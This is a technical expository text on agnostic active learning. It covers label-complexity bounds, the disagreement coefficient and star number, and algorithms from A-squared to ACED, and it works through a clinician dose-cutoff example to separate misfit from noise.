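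Hanneke credits Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni with the next advance, an algorithm whose label count depends less on θ. One factor of θ can be removed by replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which takes the variance into account. Any two surviving hypotheses differ on a fraction of at most 2(2ν + γ) of all inputs, which may be a small part of the region of disagreement. On the rest of the region they are both right or both wrong, so those labels add no random error to the comparison between them. Bernstein's inequality therefore reduces the number of labels in proportion to the share of the region on which the two hypotheses differ. The number of labels needed in a round falls to about dθ(2ν + γ)²/γ².

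The decision-tree paper quotes the resulting bound from Hanneke's 2014 survey. Up to a constant, the number of labels is

θ · ( ν²/ε² + ln(1/ε) ) · ( d ln θ + ln( ln(1/ε)/δ ) ).

In the dose example, with θ = 2, d = 1, ν = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,090. Switching to the class of intervals doubles both θ and d but removes the misfit, so ν = 0 and the result falls to about 134. The formula omits a constant, so neither figure is the number of labels to plan for, but comparing them shows that a richer class can need fewer labels if it fits the intended concept better.

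The formula requires a value for ν before learning starts. A practitioner can get a rough one by fitting a rule and testing it on separate, randomly drawn labeled examples. If the rule errs on 40 out of 400, its true error rate is probably between 0.07 and 0.13. This gives only an upper bound on ν, since a better rule may exist. Even if the fitted rule were the best one, ν²/ε² could be anywhere from 49 to 169 when ε = 0.01, because squaring ν widens the range.

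The decision-tree paper avoids the need for ν by guaranteeing instead that its algorithm returns a rule with an error rate of at most (1 + ε)ν. For ε = 0.1, the rule makes at most 10 per cent more mistakes than the best one. Substituting εν for ε reduces the term ν²/ε² to 1/ε². A user cannot simply run an older algorithm with εν in place of ε, because estimating ν accurately enough takes a number of labels that grows as 1/ν. The new algorithm's bound contains θ²/ε² instead, which brings back the second factor of θ.

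### The cost that no learner can avoid

Kääriäinen's lower bound means that better analysis cannot remove ν²/ε². Its proof reduces learning to finding out which way a coin is biased.

Suppose H contains two rules that agree, correctly, on four fifths of all inputs. On the remaining fifth, one rule labels everything positive and the other labels everything negative. The person's answers there are random, with a probability of either 0.525 or 0.475 of being positive. The better rule has an error rate of 0.2 × 0.475 = 0.095 and the worse one 0.105, a difference of 0.01. For any ε below that, the learner has to determine which answer is more likely. To be right 95 per cent of the time, it needs about 1,100 labels from that fifth.

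In general, the contested part has probability about 2ν, and the learner must detect a bias of about ε/(4ν) in its labels. The number of labels needed to detect a bias grows with one over its square, so an active learner needs on the order of ν²/ε² labels from the contested part. A passive learner must detect the same bias but cannot choose which points to label. Only a fraction of about 2ν of its labels fall in the contested part, so dividing ν²/ε² by 2ν gives the order of its total, ν/ε². In the example, that fraction is a fifth, and the passive learner needs about 5,400 labels.

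Passive learning therefore also needs fewer labels when ν is small. *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime* (Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas, 2025) studies this case. The usual figure of 1/ε² allows for any ν up to one half. For ν = 0.1, omitting d and all constants, the leading terms are as follows.

| ε | Active learning, ν²/ε² | Passive learning if ν is known to be small, ν/ε² | Passive learning in the worst case, 1/ε² |
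|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

At ε = 0.01 and ν = 0.1, the estimate is 100 labels for active learning and 1,000 for a passive learner that can use the value of ν. This is the fair comparison, and it suggests that choosing the labels reduces the number needed by a factor of 1/ν = 10. The worst-case passive figure of 10,000 makes the reduction look like a factor of 100 because it doesn't take ν into account.

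That factor is the same in every row. When ε is larger than ν, an active learner may need only about log(1/ε) labels where a passive one needs 1/ε, so its advantage grows as ε falls. When ε is smaller than ν, the number of labels grows as 1/ε² for both learners, and the advantage stops growing. Hanneke (2011) notes the same limit for A-squared and its successor. For any fixed ν above zero, their general bounds improve on passive learning by at most a constant factor.

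A bound containing θ does not guarantee even that factor. In the derivation above, r never falls below 2ν and the disagreement region has probability at most 1, so θ can be as large as 1/(2ν). At that value, θν²/ε² becomes ν/(2ε²), which is the number of labels passive learning needs, up to a constant. For example, with linear separators in 100 dimensions and ν = 0.1, the learner may have to keep every separator within distance 0.2 of the best one. Those separators disagree on almost the whole sphere, so querying only where they disagree is nearly the same as random sampling.

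The coin example relies on random answers, but misfit alone can require just as many labels. Suppose someone tossed a coin once for every possible dose and used the results to fix the clinician's answers. The clinician would then always give the same answer for the same dose, but a learner that never meets the same dose twice could not tell this from noise. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) analyses passive learning when a fixed function outside the class determines every label. The result depends on the diameter K of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which two of its rules can differ. If K is infinite, as it is for cutoffs on a line, the number of labels needed in the worst case is still of order 1/ε². If K is finite, the learner can memorise the answers it has seen, and the dependence on K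 and ε improves to K^(1/3)/ε. For K = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, K^(1/3)/ε is 1,000, while 1/ε² is 10,000.

### Why the dose example is cheaper than its bound

Two numbers, ν and ε, say nothing about where the best rule's mistakes fall. Hanneke uses a finer description, the Tsybakov noise condition, which holds if for some μ > 0 and κ ≥ 1 every rule h in H satisfies

err(h) − ν ≥ μ · Pr[h(X) ≠ h*(X)]^κ.

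Under this condition, a rule that differs noticeably from h* must also have noticeably higher error. The condition is strictest at κ = 1, where the extra error is at least proportional to the rule's distance from h*.

The dose example satisfies the condition with κ = 1. A cutoff at 0.6 differs from the best one on a tenth of the doses and has an error rate exactly 0.1 higher. In the version with coin flips between 0.4 and 0.6, all cutoffs in that range are equally good, so no κ works.

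Under this condition, rules within γ of the best error rate are within a distance of order γ^(1/κ) of h*, and this bound replaces 2ν + γ in the derivation. A round then needs about θγ^(2/κ − 2) labels. For κ = 1 the exponent is zero, so every round needs the same number of labels and the total grows as log(1/ε) even though ν is 0.1, which is why the overdoses did not slow the dose learner.

For κ = 2, the number of labels grows as 1/ε for active learning and as 1/ε^1.5 for passive learning. These rates give 100 and 1,000 at ε = 0.01, and 10,000 and 1,000,000 at ε = 0.0001, so the advantage keeps growing instead of levelling off at 1/ν. Hanneke proved that A-squared improves on the known passive rates in this way whenever θ is finite. The user can run the algorithm without knowing κ, but cannot predict the reduction in labels without it.

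### The star number

A bound containing the disagreement coefficient θ describes the hardest problem with that θ, so a particular problem may need fewer labels. Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* that the only justification for the coefficient comes from minimax lower bounds, which describe how many labels the best algorithm needs on the hardest problem of a given kind.

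Minimax analysis can also assume the worst possible distribution of inputs. The number of labels needed then depends only on the class, but the VC dimension is not enough to determine it. Cutoffs have VC dimension 1 and intervals have 2, so passive learning needs about the same number of labels for both. Yet when the class contains a perfect rule, active learning reduces that number to about log(1/ε) for cutoffs, while for intervals it stays near 1/ε in the worst case.

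The star number accounts for this difference. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) gives the formal definition. Points x₁, ..., x_s form a star set around a rule h if, for each point, H contains a rule that disagrees with h at that point and agrees with h at all the others. The star number is the size of the largest star set.

Cutoffs have star number 2. Moving a cutoff past the nearest point on either side changes only that point's label, but changing a third point's label always changes one of these two as well. Intervals have an infinite star number. If the central rule accepts only a tiny interval containing none of the chosen points, another tiny interval can contain any one of them and no others. Straight lines in the plane also have an infinite star number, because a line can separate any one of a set of points on a circle from the rest.

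A star set gives a lower bound on the number of labels. If the inputs are spread evenly over s star points, and the correct rule is either the central one or any of the s others, a label at one point gives almost no information about the remaining points. A learner that needs an error rate below 1/s therefore has to query nearly all of them. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) uses such a construction and explains why θ cannot exceed the number of points in it. Every other rule is at least 1/s away from the central one, and at that distance or beyond, the disagreement region can at most cover all the inputs.

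Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, proved that the star number equals the largest value θ can take over all distributions. The same holds for almost every other complexity measure used in earlier work on active learning. For cutoffs, θ is therefore at most 2 however the doses are distributed. For linear separators, θ is near 2.5√d under the uniform distribution but can be arbitrarily large under other distributions.

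Hanneke and Yang then worked out the minimax number of labels under several kinds of noise. With Tsybakov noise, active learning needs fewer labels than passive learning for any class of finite VC dimension, except at extreme values of the noise parameters. When the noise is low, the number of labels needed depends largely on the star number. When it is high, all classes with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number, whatever their star numbers. This is because most of the labels are used to work out which label is more likely at noisy points, which takes the same number of labels in any class.

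The algorithm differs from A-squared in how it uses labels inside the disagreement region. It requests repeated labels at effectively the same point to find the majority label, and it estimates how much the labels vary. When they are close to evenly split, it stops early, because either choice will be wrong about half the time and picking the worse one adds little error.

These results do not settle the case where no hypothesis in the class is correct. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, noise models such as Tsybakov's assume that the class contains the underlying labelling rule and that only random mistakes hide it. Repeating questions can reveal such a rule but, as with the overdoses, does not help when the class does not contain the rule.

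### A bound without the coefficient

Hanneke's 2025 result, which removes θ from the leading term, covers misfit as well as noise. The optimal leading term is always smaller than the passive one by a factor proportional to ν. Ignoring constants, the first two columns of the table above, multiplied by d, therefore hold for every class of finite VC dimension. For linear separators in 100 dimensions with ν = 0.1, the older bounds gave no saving, while the new one gives a saving of about a factor of ten once ε is small enough.

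A learner that samples evenly from the disagreement region cannot match the lower bound in general. If that region covers nearly all inputs and the contested coin flips occupy a fifth of it, four out of five labels fall on other inputs and don't help settle the contested ones. Matching the bound requires concentrating labels on the contested fifth, so Hanneke's result uses a new general algorithm rather than a better analysis of an old one.

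The "always better" in the title refers to the leading term of the label bound, which dominates when ε becomes small while ν stays fixed. At larger ε, other terms can dominate. For intervals, finding a narrow positive range takes on the order of 1/ε labels in the worst case, even when ν = 0, so the bound must contain another term at least that large. The leading term ν²/ε² exceeds 1/ε only when ε is below ν². That threshold is 0.01 for ν = 0.1 and 0.0001 for ν = 0.01. If both ν and ε are 0.01, the leading term is 1 and the search term is 100, while passive learning needs about 200 in the same units, so active learning reduces the number of labels by at most a factor of about two.

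The saving also depends on how well the class fits. At ν = 0.01 the leading terms differ by a factor of 100, and at ν = 0.4 by only 2.5. A poorly fitting class therefore requires more labels and reduces the benefit of choosing which examples to label. Saving labels does not reduce ν.

All these bounds count only labels, leaving out computing time and the number of unlabelled inputs the learner has to inspect. Hanneke and Yang expect their methods to need a very large number of unlabelled inputs. Sharma proved that, for linear separators in three or more dimensions and any limit on unlabelled inputs fixed in advance, there is a smooth distribution on which the learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels, as many as passive learning needs, even though a perfect separator exists.

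## Choosing a version that can be computed

A-squared is easy to run on 101 cutoffs, but it is rarely easy to run on a richer class. The algorithm needs error bounds for every surviving rule, and before requesting an input's label it must check whether any two surviving rules disagree on that input. If the class is infinite, the algorithm must first replace it with an ε-net, a finite set that contains a rule within distance ε of every rule in H. For linear separators in 25 dimensions, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere and ε = 0.01, the net must contain more than 10³⁶ rules.

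Ordinary training programs avoid this problem because they search H directly for a rule that makes few mistakes on labelled examples, without listing the rules. Most practical versions of agnostic active learning replace the list of survivors with a few calls to such a program. Their proofs assume that every call finds the rule with the fewest mistakes, but real programs often find only an approximately best rule.

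### Fitting the data twice

*A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) reduced the search for disagreement to fitting two hypotheses. The learner keeps a set T of examples whose labels it requested and a set S of examples whose labels it inferred. When an input x arrives, the learner does the following.

1. Find the rule that labels x positive, matches every label in S and makes the fewest mistakes on T.
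2. Do the same with x labelled negative.
3. Compare the two rules' error rates on S and T together. If one is much higher, infer the other rule's label for x and add x to S.
4. Otherwise, buy the label and add x to T.

If e₊ and e₋ are the two error rates, "much higher" means that they differ by more than

β² + β(√e₊ + √e₋),

where β shrinks roughly as √(ln n / n) after n inputs. When both error rates are near zero, this threshold falls almost as fast as 1/n, while an ordinary bound falls only as 1/√n. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni explain that their algorithm turns this modest difference between bounds into an exponential difference in the number of labels.

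Counting inferred labels as evidence is safe because the two rules being compared make the same mistakes on the inputs in S. A-squared can ignore the agreement region for the same reason. With probability at least 1 − δ, every inferred label is the one that h* would give.

In the dose example, suppose the learner has requested every overdose label so far and the observed error rates equal the true ones. A dose of 0.95 arrives. The best cutoff that accepts it is 0.5, with an error rate of 0.1, and the best one that rejects it is 1, with an error rate of 0.4. With δ = 0.05, the difference of 0.3 passes the threshold after about 1,900 doses. From then on the learner infers "acceptable" for every overdose without asking the clinician, which agrees with h* but is the opposite of the label the clinician would give.

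The inferred labels also make h* look more accurate than it is. After 19,000 doses, only the 190 or so overdoses from the early phase count as mistakes, so the cutoff at 0.5 has an observed error rate of 1 per cent instead of 10. The learner can still rank its candidates correctly, but the stored data are no longer a fair sample of the clinician's answers. Someone who later uses them to fit a class with an upper limit would learn that most overdoses are acceptable.

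The method never requests more labels than there are inputs in the stream, which is about the number passive learning needs for the same error. For linear separators on a uniform sphere in d dimensions, its label bound grows as d^1.5, compared with at least d² for A-squared. Dasgupta and colleagues also ran small simulations. In one run, where the true rule was an interval and a tenth of the labels were wrong at random, the learner requested 2,141 labels from a stream of 10,000 inputs. In another, with boxes in the plane and 1 per cent of labels wrong, it requested 509 out of 1,000. Early requests were spread over all the inputs, and later ones were concentrated near the boundary.

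A stream of 10,000 inputs requires 20,000 fits, each of which must match all the labels inferred so far. Few standard training programs can enforce thousands of such constraints. Even without these constraints, finding the rule with the fewest mistakes is intractable in the worst case for many classes. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that their method does not make the fitting problems artificially hard, because it creates them only from the original data.

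### Weighting labels by their probability

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, gave several reasons why the methods with guarantees were not yet used in practice. The methods usually had to list the rules, and their error bounds were so loose that they requested far more labels than necessary. They also measured only whether predictions were right or wrong, while many training programs minimise a graded penalty, such as the logistic loss, which grows as a prediction gets further from the correct label.

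An alternative is for the learner to calculate a probability p for each input and request the label with that probability. Each requested label gets the weight 1/p, so a label that the learner had a one in ten chance of requesting counts ten times. After n inputs, the estimated error rate of a rule is the total weight of its mistakes divided by n.

Suppose 1,000 doses arrive, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The learner requests every label between 0.4 and 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. On average it requests 200 labels in the middle and 80 elsewhere. The cutoff at 0.5 is wrong only about the 100 overdoses, and the learner sees about 10 of their labels. Without weights, the cutoff's error rate appears to be 10 out of 280, or 3.6 per cent. With weights, the 10 mistakes count as 100 out of 1,000, which gives the true error rate of 10 per cent.

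The estimate is unbiased because each overdose has a one-in-ten chance of adding 10 to the total and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds 1 on average. The same holds for any rule, including rules outside H, as long as p is never zero, because no weight can make up for a label the learner had no chance of requesting.

Large weights make individual estimates less precise. This estimate has a typical error of about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 280 labels requested at random. But the learner can still compare cutoffs near 0.5 precisely. The cutoffs at 0.5 and 0.55 differ only on doses between them, where the learner requests every label, so the comparison is as precise as if it had requested all 1,000. A good choice of p concentrates labels where the leading candidates differ and leaves some imprecision elsewhere.

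Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford set p to the largest difference in loss between any two surviving rules. If the loss only counts mistakes, p is 1 inside the disagreement region and 0 outside it, so the learner again requests every label in the region and none elsewhere. With a graded loss, p can take values in between. The method still keeps a surviving set, but if the rules are linear and the loss is convex, the learner can describe that set by constraints and find p by convex optimisation, which standard software handles well.

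They tested it on handwritten 3s and 5s from MNIST, using 1,000 training images of each digit. The active learner did about as well as one trained on every label, but requested fewer than a third of them. A simpler version trained ten decision trees on the first tenth of the data and treated them as the surviving set. It always requested a label if any two trees disagreed, and requested one with probability 0.1 if they all agreed. This version matched passive learning with 65.6 per cent of the labels. The minimum probability of 0.1 kept the weights valid for every input.

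### Dropping the surviving set

Besides requiring computation, a surviving set is vulnerable to mistakes. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* that one computational error can permanently exclude the best rule. Their algorithm keeps the weights but does not maintain a surviving set.

When the k-th input arrives, the learner finds the rule in H with the lowest weighted error, and then the best rule that gives this input the opposite label. Let G be the difference between their estimated error rates, and let a = C₀ ln k / (k − 1), where C₀ is a constant. If G is at most √a + a, the learner always requests the label. If G is larger, it requests the label with a positive probability of roughly a(1/G² + 1/G).

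This version forces only one label per fit, whereas the 2007 method has to match every label in S. The forced label affects only whether the learner requests a label. At the end, the learner chooses from all of H, so a rule that looked bad early can still be chosen. With high probability, the learner's error after n inputs is within about the same distance of ν as that of a passive learner with all n labels.

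In the dose example, G is 0.3 for a dose of 0.95, as before. With the settings from the 2010 experiments, including C₀ = 8, the learner requests nearly every overdose label during the first thousand doses. The probability of requesting one falls to about 13 per cent after 10,000 doses and 1.6 per cent after 100,000. A-squared and the 2007 method stop requesting overdose labels altogether, but this learner still requests one occasionally and gives it a weight that makes up for its rarity, so its data still contain evidence that h* gets overdoses wrong.

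Gathering that evidence requires extra labels. Even if H contains a perfect rule, the bound on the number of labels grows with the square root of the number of inputs, while the bound for the 2007 method grows only as a power of its logarithm.

The experiments used J48, a standard program for growing decision trees. To get the alternative rule, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues relabeled the leaf that the input fell into, rather than refitting the tree. The method hardly helped in telling 3s from 5s, helped moderately with all ten digits, and saved many labels on KDDCUP99, a dataset with much less noise than the 3s and 5s. This matches the theory's prediction that the savings shrink as ν rises.

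After this result, Hsu and Langford claimed a "theory victory" in a blog post, *The End of the Beginning of Active Learning*. They thought anyone who knew the theory could now use active learning in most places where supervised learning works, but that a real victory would come only when people used the methods. Among their caveats, they thought the assumption that the training program finds the rule with the lowest error might fail in practice. They also suggested experiments with models other than linear rules and decision trees.

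### Being selective inside the disagreement region

The 2007 method requests every label in the disagreement region, and the 2010 method requests nearly every one. Many of those labels may provide little information. Suppose that on most inputs in the region a single rule differs from all the others, while on a few inputs half the rules predict one label and half predict the other. A label for an input where one rule differs is evidence about only that rule, while a label for an evenly split input is evidence about all of them.

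*Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (Huang et al., 2015) introduced Active Cover, which is designed to request more of the useful labels. Much like the 2010 method, it compares the rule that best fits the data with the best-fitting rule that disagrees with it about x. If the second rule's extra error is above a threshold, x is outside the disagreement region, and the learner uses the first rule's prediction as the label. Inside the region, the learner sets the probability of requesting each label by solving an optimisation problem. The solution keeps these probabilities small while still letting the learner estimate the difference in error between every rule and the current best one precisely enough.

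The solution takes the form of a small weighted collection of rules, the "cover". For an input in the region, the learner adds up the weights of the cover rules that disagree with the current best fit. If the sum is Λ and μ is a small constant, it buys the label with probability

q/(1 + q), where q = √(μ² + Λ).

For example, if μ = 0.1, the probability is 9 per cent when no cover rule disagrees and 67 per cent when rules with a total weight of 4 disagree.

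On a problem built like the one above, Active Cover requests on the order of √n labels from n inputs, while the earlier methods request on the order of n. For 10,000 inputs, ignoring constants, that is 100 labels instead of 10,000. The general label bound does not reflect this advantage. It still depends on the disagreement coefficient θ, and its proof uses only the fact that the learner never requests labels outside the disagreement region.

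The full algorithm has to store every past example, and its cover can grow very large. For their experiments, Huang and colleagues therefore wrote an approximation, Online Active Cover, which keeps a fixed number of rules and updates them as examples arrive. The theorems do not apply to this approximation.

### The 2015 experiments

The same paper reported what it called the first empirical comparison of all the efficient agnostic methods. It used 22 binary classification datasets, ranging from about a thousand to a million examples. Every method trained a linear rule with the program Vowpal Wabbit on 80 per cent of the data, in nine random orders, and was tested on the rest. The label budgets started at 10 and doubled repeatedly up to 10,240.

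To score a method, Langford, Schapire and their co-authors measured the area under the curve of its test error against the logarithm of the number of labels. The table shows how much smaller this area was, on average, than for passive learning at its default learning rate. "Always buy in region" means that the learner requests every label inside the disagreement region and uses predicted labels outside it, in the style of the 2007 method. The adjusted threshold takes account of the current error rate.

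| Method | Best settings for each dataset | One setting for all datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Online Active Cover | 16.1% | 7.2% |
| 2010 method | 14.7% | 8.6% |
| 2010 method, adjusted threshold | 15.5% | 7.6% |
| Always buy in region | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| Always buy in region, adjusted threshold | 15.5% | 8.1% |
| Passive learning, tuned learning rate | 9.5% | 7.2% |

In the first column, every active method beats tuned passive learning by at least five percentage points, but the experimenters picked the settings for that column by looking at test results, which a practitioner cannot do before buying labels. The second column is closer to real use, though its settings were also the ones that did best on these datasets. There, the best active method beats passive learning by only 2.3 points. Online Active Cover, the most elaborate method and the one that gained the most from tuning, has practically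 no advantage.

The ranking of the methods also depended on the label budget. With one setting for all datasets, Online Active Cover did better than the two simpler methods that always request labels in the disagreement region, but only for the first few hundred labels, after which it did worse. The 2010 method and its variant started badly but overtook the others after about a hundred labels. Results varied widely with the order of the data, so small differences in the table may not hold for a new dataset.

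### Methods that do not query by disagreement

All these methods first check whether the leading rules disagree about an input. Price and Zhou give an example, with 1,024 rules and 1,034 inputs, in which this check is almost useless. A rule's labels on ten of the inputs give its number in binary, so those ten labels identify the right rule. Its labels on the other 1,024 inputs give the same number in unary and are far less informative. The rules disagree about every input, so a learner that samples evenly from the disagreement region will request about 100 labels before it reaches one of the ten useful inputs.

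Katz-Samuels and colleagues treat the choice of labels as a problem in experimental design, the branch of statistics that plans which measurements to take. Their method, ACED, starts from a fixed pool of n unlabelled examples and gives each example i a sampling probability λᵢ. The number of labels needed to tell a rule h from h* is then roughly proportional to

( sum of 1/(n²λᵢ) over the examples where h and h* differ ) / (err(h) − ν)².

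Suppose h and h* differ on 10 examples out of 100 and their error rates differ by 0.05. The formula gives 40 if every λᵢ is 1/100, and 4 if the learner samples only from those ten examples. With many rules, a probability that helps to rule out one may not help to rule out another, so ACED chooses the λᵢ that minimize the formula's largest value over all rules. It treats rules within ε of the best as if they were ε away, because the learner does not need to tell them apart.

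Nobody knows h* or the error rates beforehand, so the method works in stages and uses the labels from each stage to plan the next. Its label bound is never worse than the disagreement-based bounds, apart from logarithmic factors. For some pools of n examples, it is smaller by a factor of about √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million. The version that achieves this bound is too slow to run. A second version needs only a training program that accepts weighted examples, but its guarantee is somewhat weaker.

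ACED is attractive in practice because it has no constant like C₀ to set. Katz-Samuels and colleagues compared it with the 2010 method, its variants and Online Active Cover on four image tasks with 10,000 to 50,000 examples each, using linear rules. On all four, ACED needed the fewest labels to match the accuracy of passive learning on the whole pool. On the MNIST digits, Online Active Cover stopped requesting labels very early, and with a larger C₀ it easily became worse than passive learning. On images of T-shirts and trousers, which a linear rule can separate perfectly, the older methods did almost exactly as well as passive learning.

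These results support the 2015 finding that tuning is a serious problem, but they are weaker evidence of how much better ACED is. Most of the older methods were run only once, some of them in a different program. The plots show the best accuracy reached so far rather than the current accuracy. The tested version of ACED also used a simple average of the labels instead of the estimator in the theorems.

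Price and Zhou's algorithm gives every rule a weight and reduces it slightly, for example by 1 per cent, each time the rule contradicts a label. If the first dose in the example is an overdose, CAL deletes the cutoff at 0.5, while this algorithm lowers its weight from 1 to 0.99. It then calculates the share of the total weight on the less popular label for each input. When the 101 cutoffs have equal weights, this share is about one half at a dose of 0.5 and 5 per cent at 0.95, so the algorithm starts near the middle.

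The algorithm chooses at random among inputs with a high share instead of always taking the highest. In the agnostic setting, the best rule could be wrong on the input with the highest share, and a learner that always asked for that input's label would learn nothing. When a cluster of similar rules holds most of the weight, the algorithm also halves the cluster's share of the weight before choosing an input, so that the cluster doesn't hide a better rule elsewhere.

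If the best possible algorithm for the same rules and the same distribution of inputs needs m* labels, this one needs on the order of m* · ln|H|, although the values of ν and ε may differ by constant factors between the two. For a million rules, ln|H| is about 14. Price and Zhou also prove that beating a factor of this order is NP-hard in general, so almost certainly no fast algorithm can do it.

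The guarantee holds only if ε is at least a constant multiple of ν. In the dose example, with ν = 0.1, a target of ε = 0.01 would be ten times too small even if that constant were 1. The learner must also know the distribution of inputs and be able to request the label of any input. Its running time grows with the number of rules and the number of inputs, so it has the same problem as A-squared for a class that needs 10³⁶ rules.

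### Neural networks

The experiments described here used linear rules, decision trees or simple shapes such as intervals, so they are poor evidence about neural networks. Two difficulties are likely. A large network can often change its prediction on one input while keeping nearly all its others, so forcing the opposite label adds almost no mistakes. G is then close to zero for every input, and the 2010 method would request every label. Two training runs on the same data can also end with different error rates. If the difference exceeds the threshold, comparing two fits mostly measures the randomness of training.

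Zhu's dissertation gives active learning algorithms for neural networks and proves that their label counts are close to the best possible in the worst case. The algorithms use regression under a convex loss instead of searching for the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes. The largest reductions in label count are possible only if the learner may decline to answer uncertain cases for a fixed penalty. These results are theorems about label counts and do not show how the disagreement methods above perform on trained networks.

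### Comparing the options

If the class of rules may change later, the 2010 method is the safest default, because its weighted labels remain valid for a different class. If the class is fixed and nothing can be tuned, the 2015 results support the simple method that requests every label in the disagreement region. In both cases, a passive learner trained on a random sample is a useful addition, because a well-chosen learning rate accounted for much of the improvement in the 2015 experiments.

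| Method | Main assumptions | What the learner must compute | What the labels can be reused for | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-squared (2006) | Random inputs from one distribution | Error bounds for every surviving rule | Comparing the surviving rules | The class is small or simple, like cutoffs |
| Two forced fits (2007) | As above, and exact fitting | Two fits per input that match all inferred labels | Comparing rules that match the inferred labels | The class is settled and exact fitting is cheap |
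| Importance weighting (2009) | Random inputs; a minimum p if the labels are for reuse | Largest difference in loss among survivors | Any class, if p was never zero | Linear rules with a graded, convex loss |
| No surviving set (2010) | Random inputs and good fitting | The best fit, and the best fit with one label forced | Any class, using the weights | The class or training program may change |
| Active Cover (2015) | Random inputs and good fitting | The same two fits, plus a cover of rules | Weighted labels inside the region only; labels elsewhere are predictions | A few hundred labels at most, and similar data for tuning |
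| ACED (2021) | A fixed pool of examples | Many weighted fits to plan the sampling | Any class on the same pool, if every example had a chance of selection | A fixed pool and no way to tune settings |
| Price and Zhou (2023) | Known input distribution, free choice of inputs, ε at least of order ν | A weight for every rule, and the split of weight at every input | Other classes only with extra random labels, because some inputs had no chance of selection | A small class that fits well, and very expensive labels |

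## What closeness to the best available rule promises about the intended concept

Most of the methods above share one guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner outputs a rule g with

err(g) ≤ ν + ε.

If some rule in H matches the intended concept exactly and the person answers correctly, then ν is zero and g differs from the intended concept on at most a share ε of inputs. The user can make ε as small as they like by collecting more labels. The intended concept is also one of the surviving rules, so the survivors are right wherever they all agree.

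In the agnostic setting, h* takes the place of the intended concept. A-squared keeps h* as long as its bounds hold, so when all the surviving hypotheses agree on a label, they agree with h*, and the label is correct only where h* is correct. After the first round of the dose example, every surviving cutoff wrongly accepts a dose of 0.95.

### More labels do not reduce ν

More labels reduce only ε. The dose learner's error rate comes within 0.01 of the best cutoff's after 3,462 labels. A million more would bring it closer, but its error rate would never fall below 0.1 and it would go on approving every overdose. The user doesn't know ν, so a learner that has reached ε = 0.01 may be wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, if ν is 0, or on 41 per cent, if ν is 0.4.

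Since ν is the lowest error rate in H, there are only two ways to get below it. One is to change H. Adding rules can never raise ν, but it lowers ν only if a new rule fits better than the best existing one. Suppose the user adds every reversed cutoff, "acceptable if x is below t", to the dose class. The best of these rejects everything and has an error rate of 0.4, so ν stays at 0.1. Replacing the cutoffs with intervals brings ν to zero. Both new classes have VC dimension 2, so they are equally flexible by that measure, but only an interval can set both a lower and an upper limit.

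The other way is to let the learner output a rule outside H, which theorists call improper learning. For example, a learner could accept a dose if the cutoff at 0.5 accepts it and the cutoff at 0.9 rejects it. Neither cutoff alone has an upper limit, but the combination fits the clinician's answers perfectly. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) uses improper learning. It drops the approach of an earlier algorithm for the same kind of problem, which narrowed down a single surviving set. That approach works only if the class contains a correct model.

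Abstention also takes the learner outside H. In *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021) let the output rule decline to label some inputs, with a penalty for each just below 1/2, the average loss of a random guess. For a penalty of 0.49, they prove that the share of inputs labeled wrongly plus 0.49 times the share declined is at most ν + ε. If the disagreement coefficient is bounded, the number of labels grows only as log²(1/ε), even when no hypothesis in H is correct, although the bound also contains a factor of 10,000 at this penalty.

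In the dose example, declining every dose above 0.9 would lower the total to 0.049. The theorem does not require the learner to find this solution, because the plain cutoff at 0.5 already has a total of 0.1. An improper learner can do better than ν, but a guarantee of ν + ε doesn't ensure that it will.

For some classes, even ν + ε is too much to expect from a fast algorithm. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies linear separators that need not pass through the centre, with inputs from a Gaussian distribution. For passive learners, known lower bounds on the computation needed to reach ν + ε grow as the dimension raised to a power that increases as ε falls. The paper's efficient learner guarantees an error rate within a constant factor of ν. That factor makes no difference when ν is zero, but under misfit it increases the error the guarantee allows. With a factor of 3, ν =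 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 3ν + ε = 0.31, and any cutoff from 0.29 to 0.71 would satisfy it.

### The same ν from misfit and from noise

The noisy variant of the dose example, in which one answer in ten is randomly flipped, has the same ν as the original, but its best cutoff matches the intended concept everywhere.

A short calculation shows how misfit and noise combine. Let q be the probability of a flip, and m the share of inputs on which a rule h differs from the intended concept. A label contradicts h if h is wrong and the label is not flipped, or if h is right and the label is flipped. Therefore

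err(h) = (1 − q)m + q(1 − m) = q + (1 − 2q)m,

and solving for m gives

m = (err(h) − q)/(1 − 2q).

For an error rate of 0.1, m is 0.1 if q = 0, about 0.056 if q = 0.05, and 0 if q = 0.1. The error rate alone doesn't determine which of these values is correct, so the user has to learn about q another way.

| | Original example | Noisy variant |
|---|---|---|
| Intended concept | Acceptable from 0.5 to 0.9 | Acceptable from 0.5 up |
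| Clinician's answers | Always correct | One in ten flipped at random |
| ν | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Where labels contradict h* | Every dose above 0.9 | A tenth of doses in every range |
| Share of doses on which h* differs from the intended concept | 0.1 | 0 |
| ν if the class is all intervals | 0 | 0.1 |

Hanneke and Yang call noise "benign" if H contains the Bayes-optimal rule, which gives each input its more probable label, and that rule's error rate is at most ν. "Agnostic" noise requires only that some rule in H has an error rate of at most ν. The noise in the variant is benign, but the noise in the original is not, because the original's Bayes-optimal rule is the clinician's own range, which has an upper limit and is therefore not in H.

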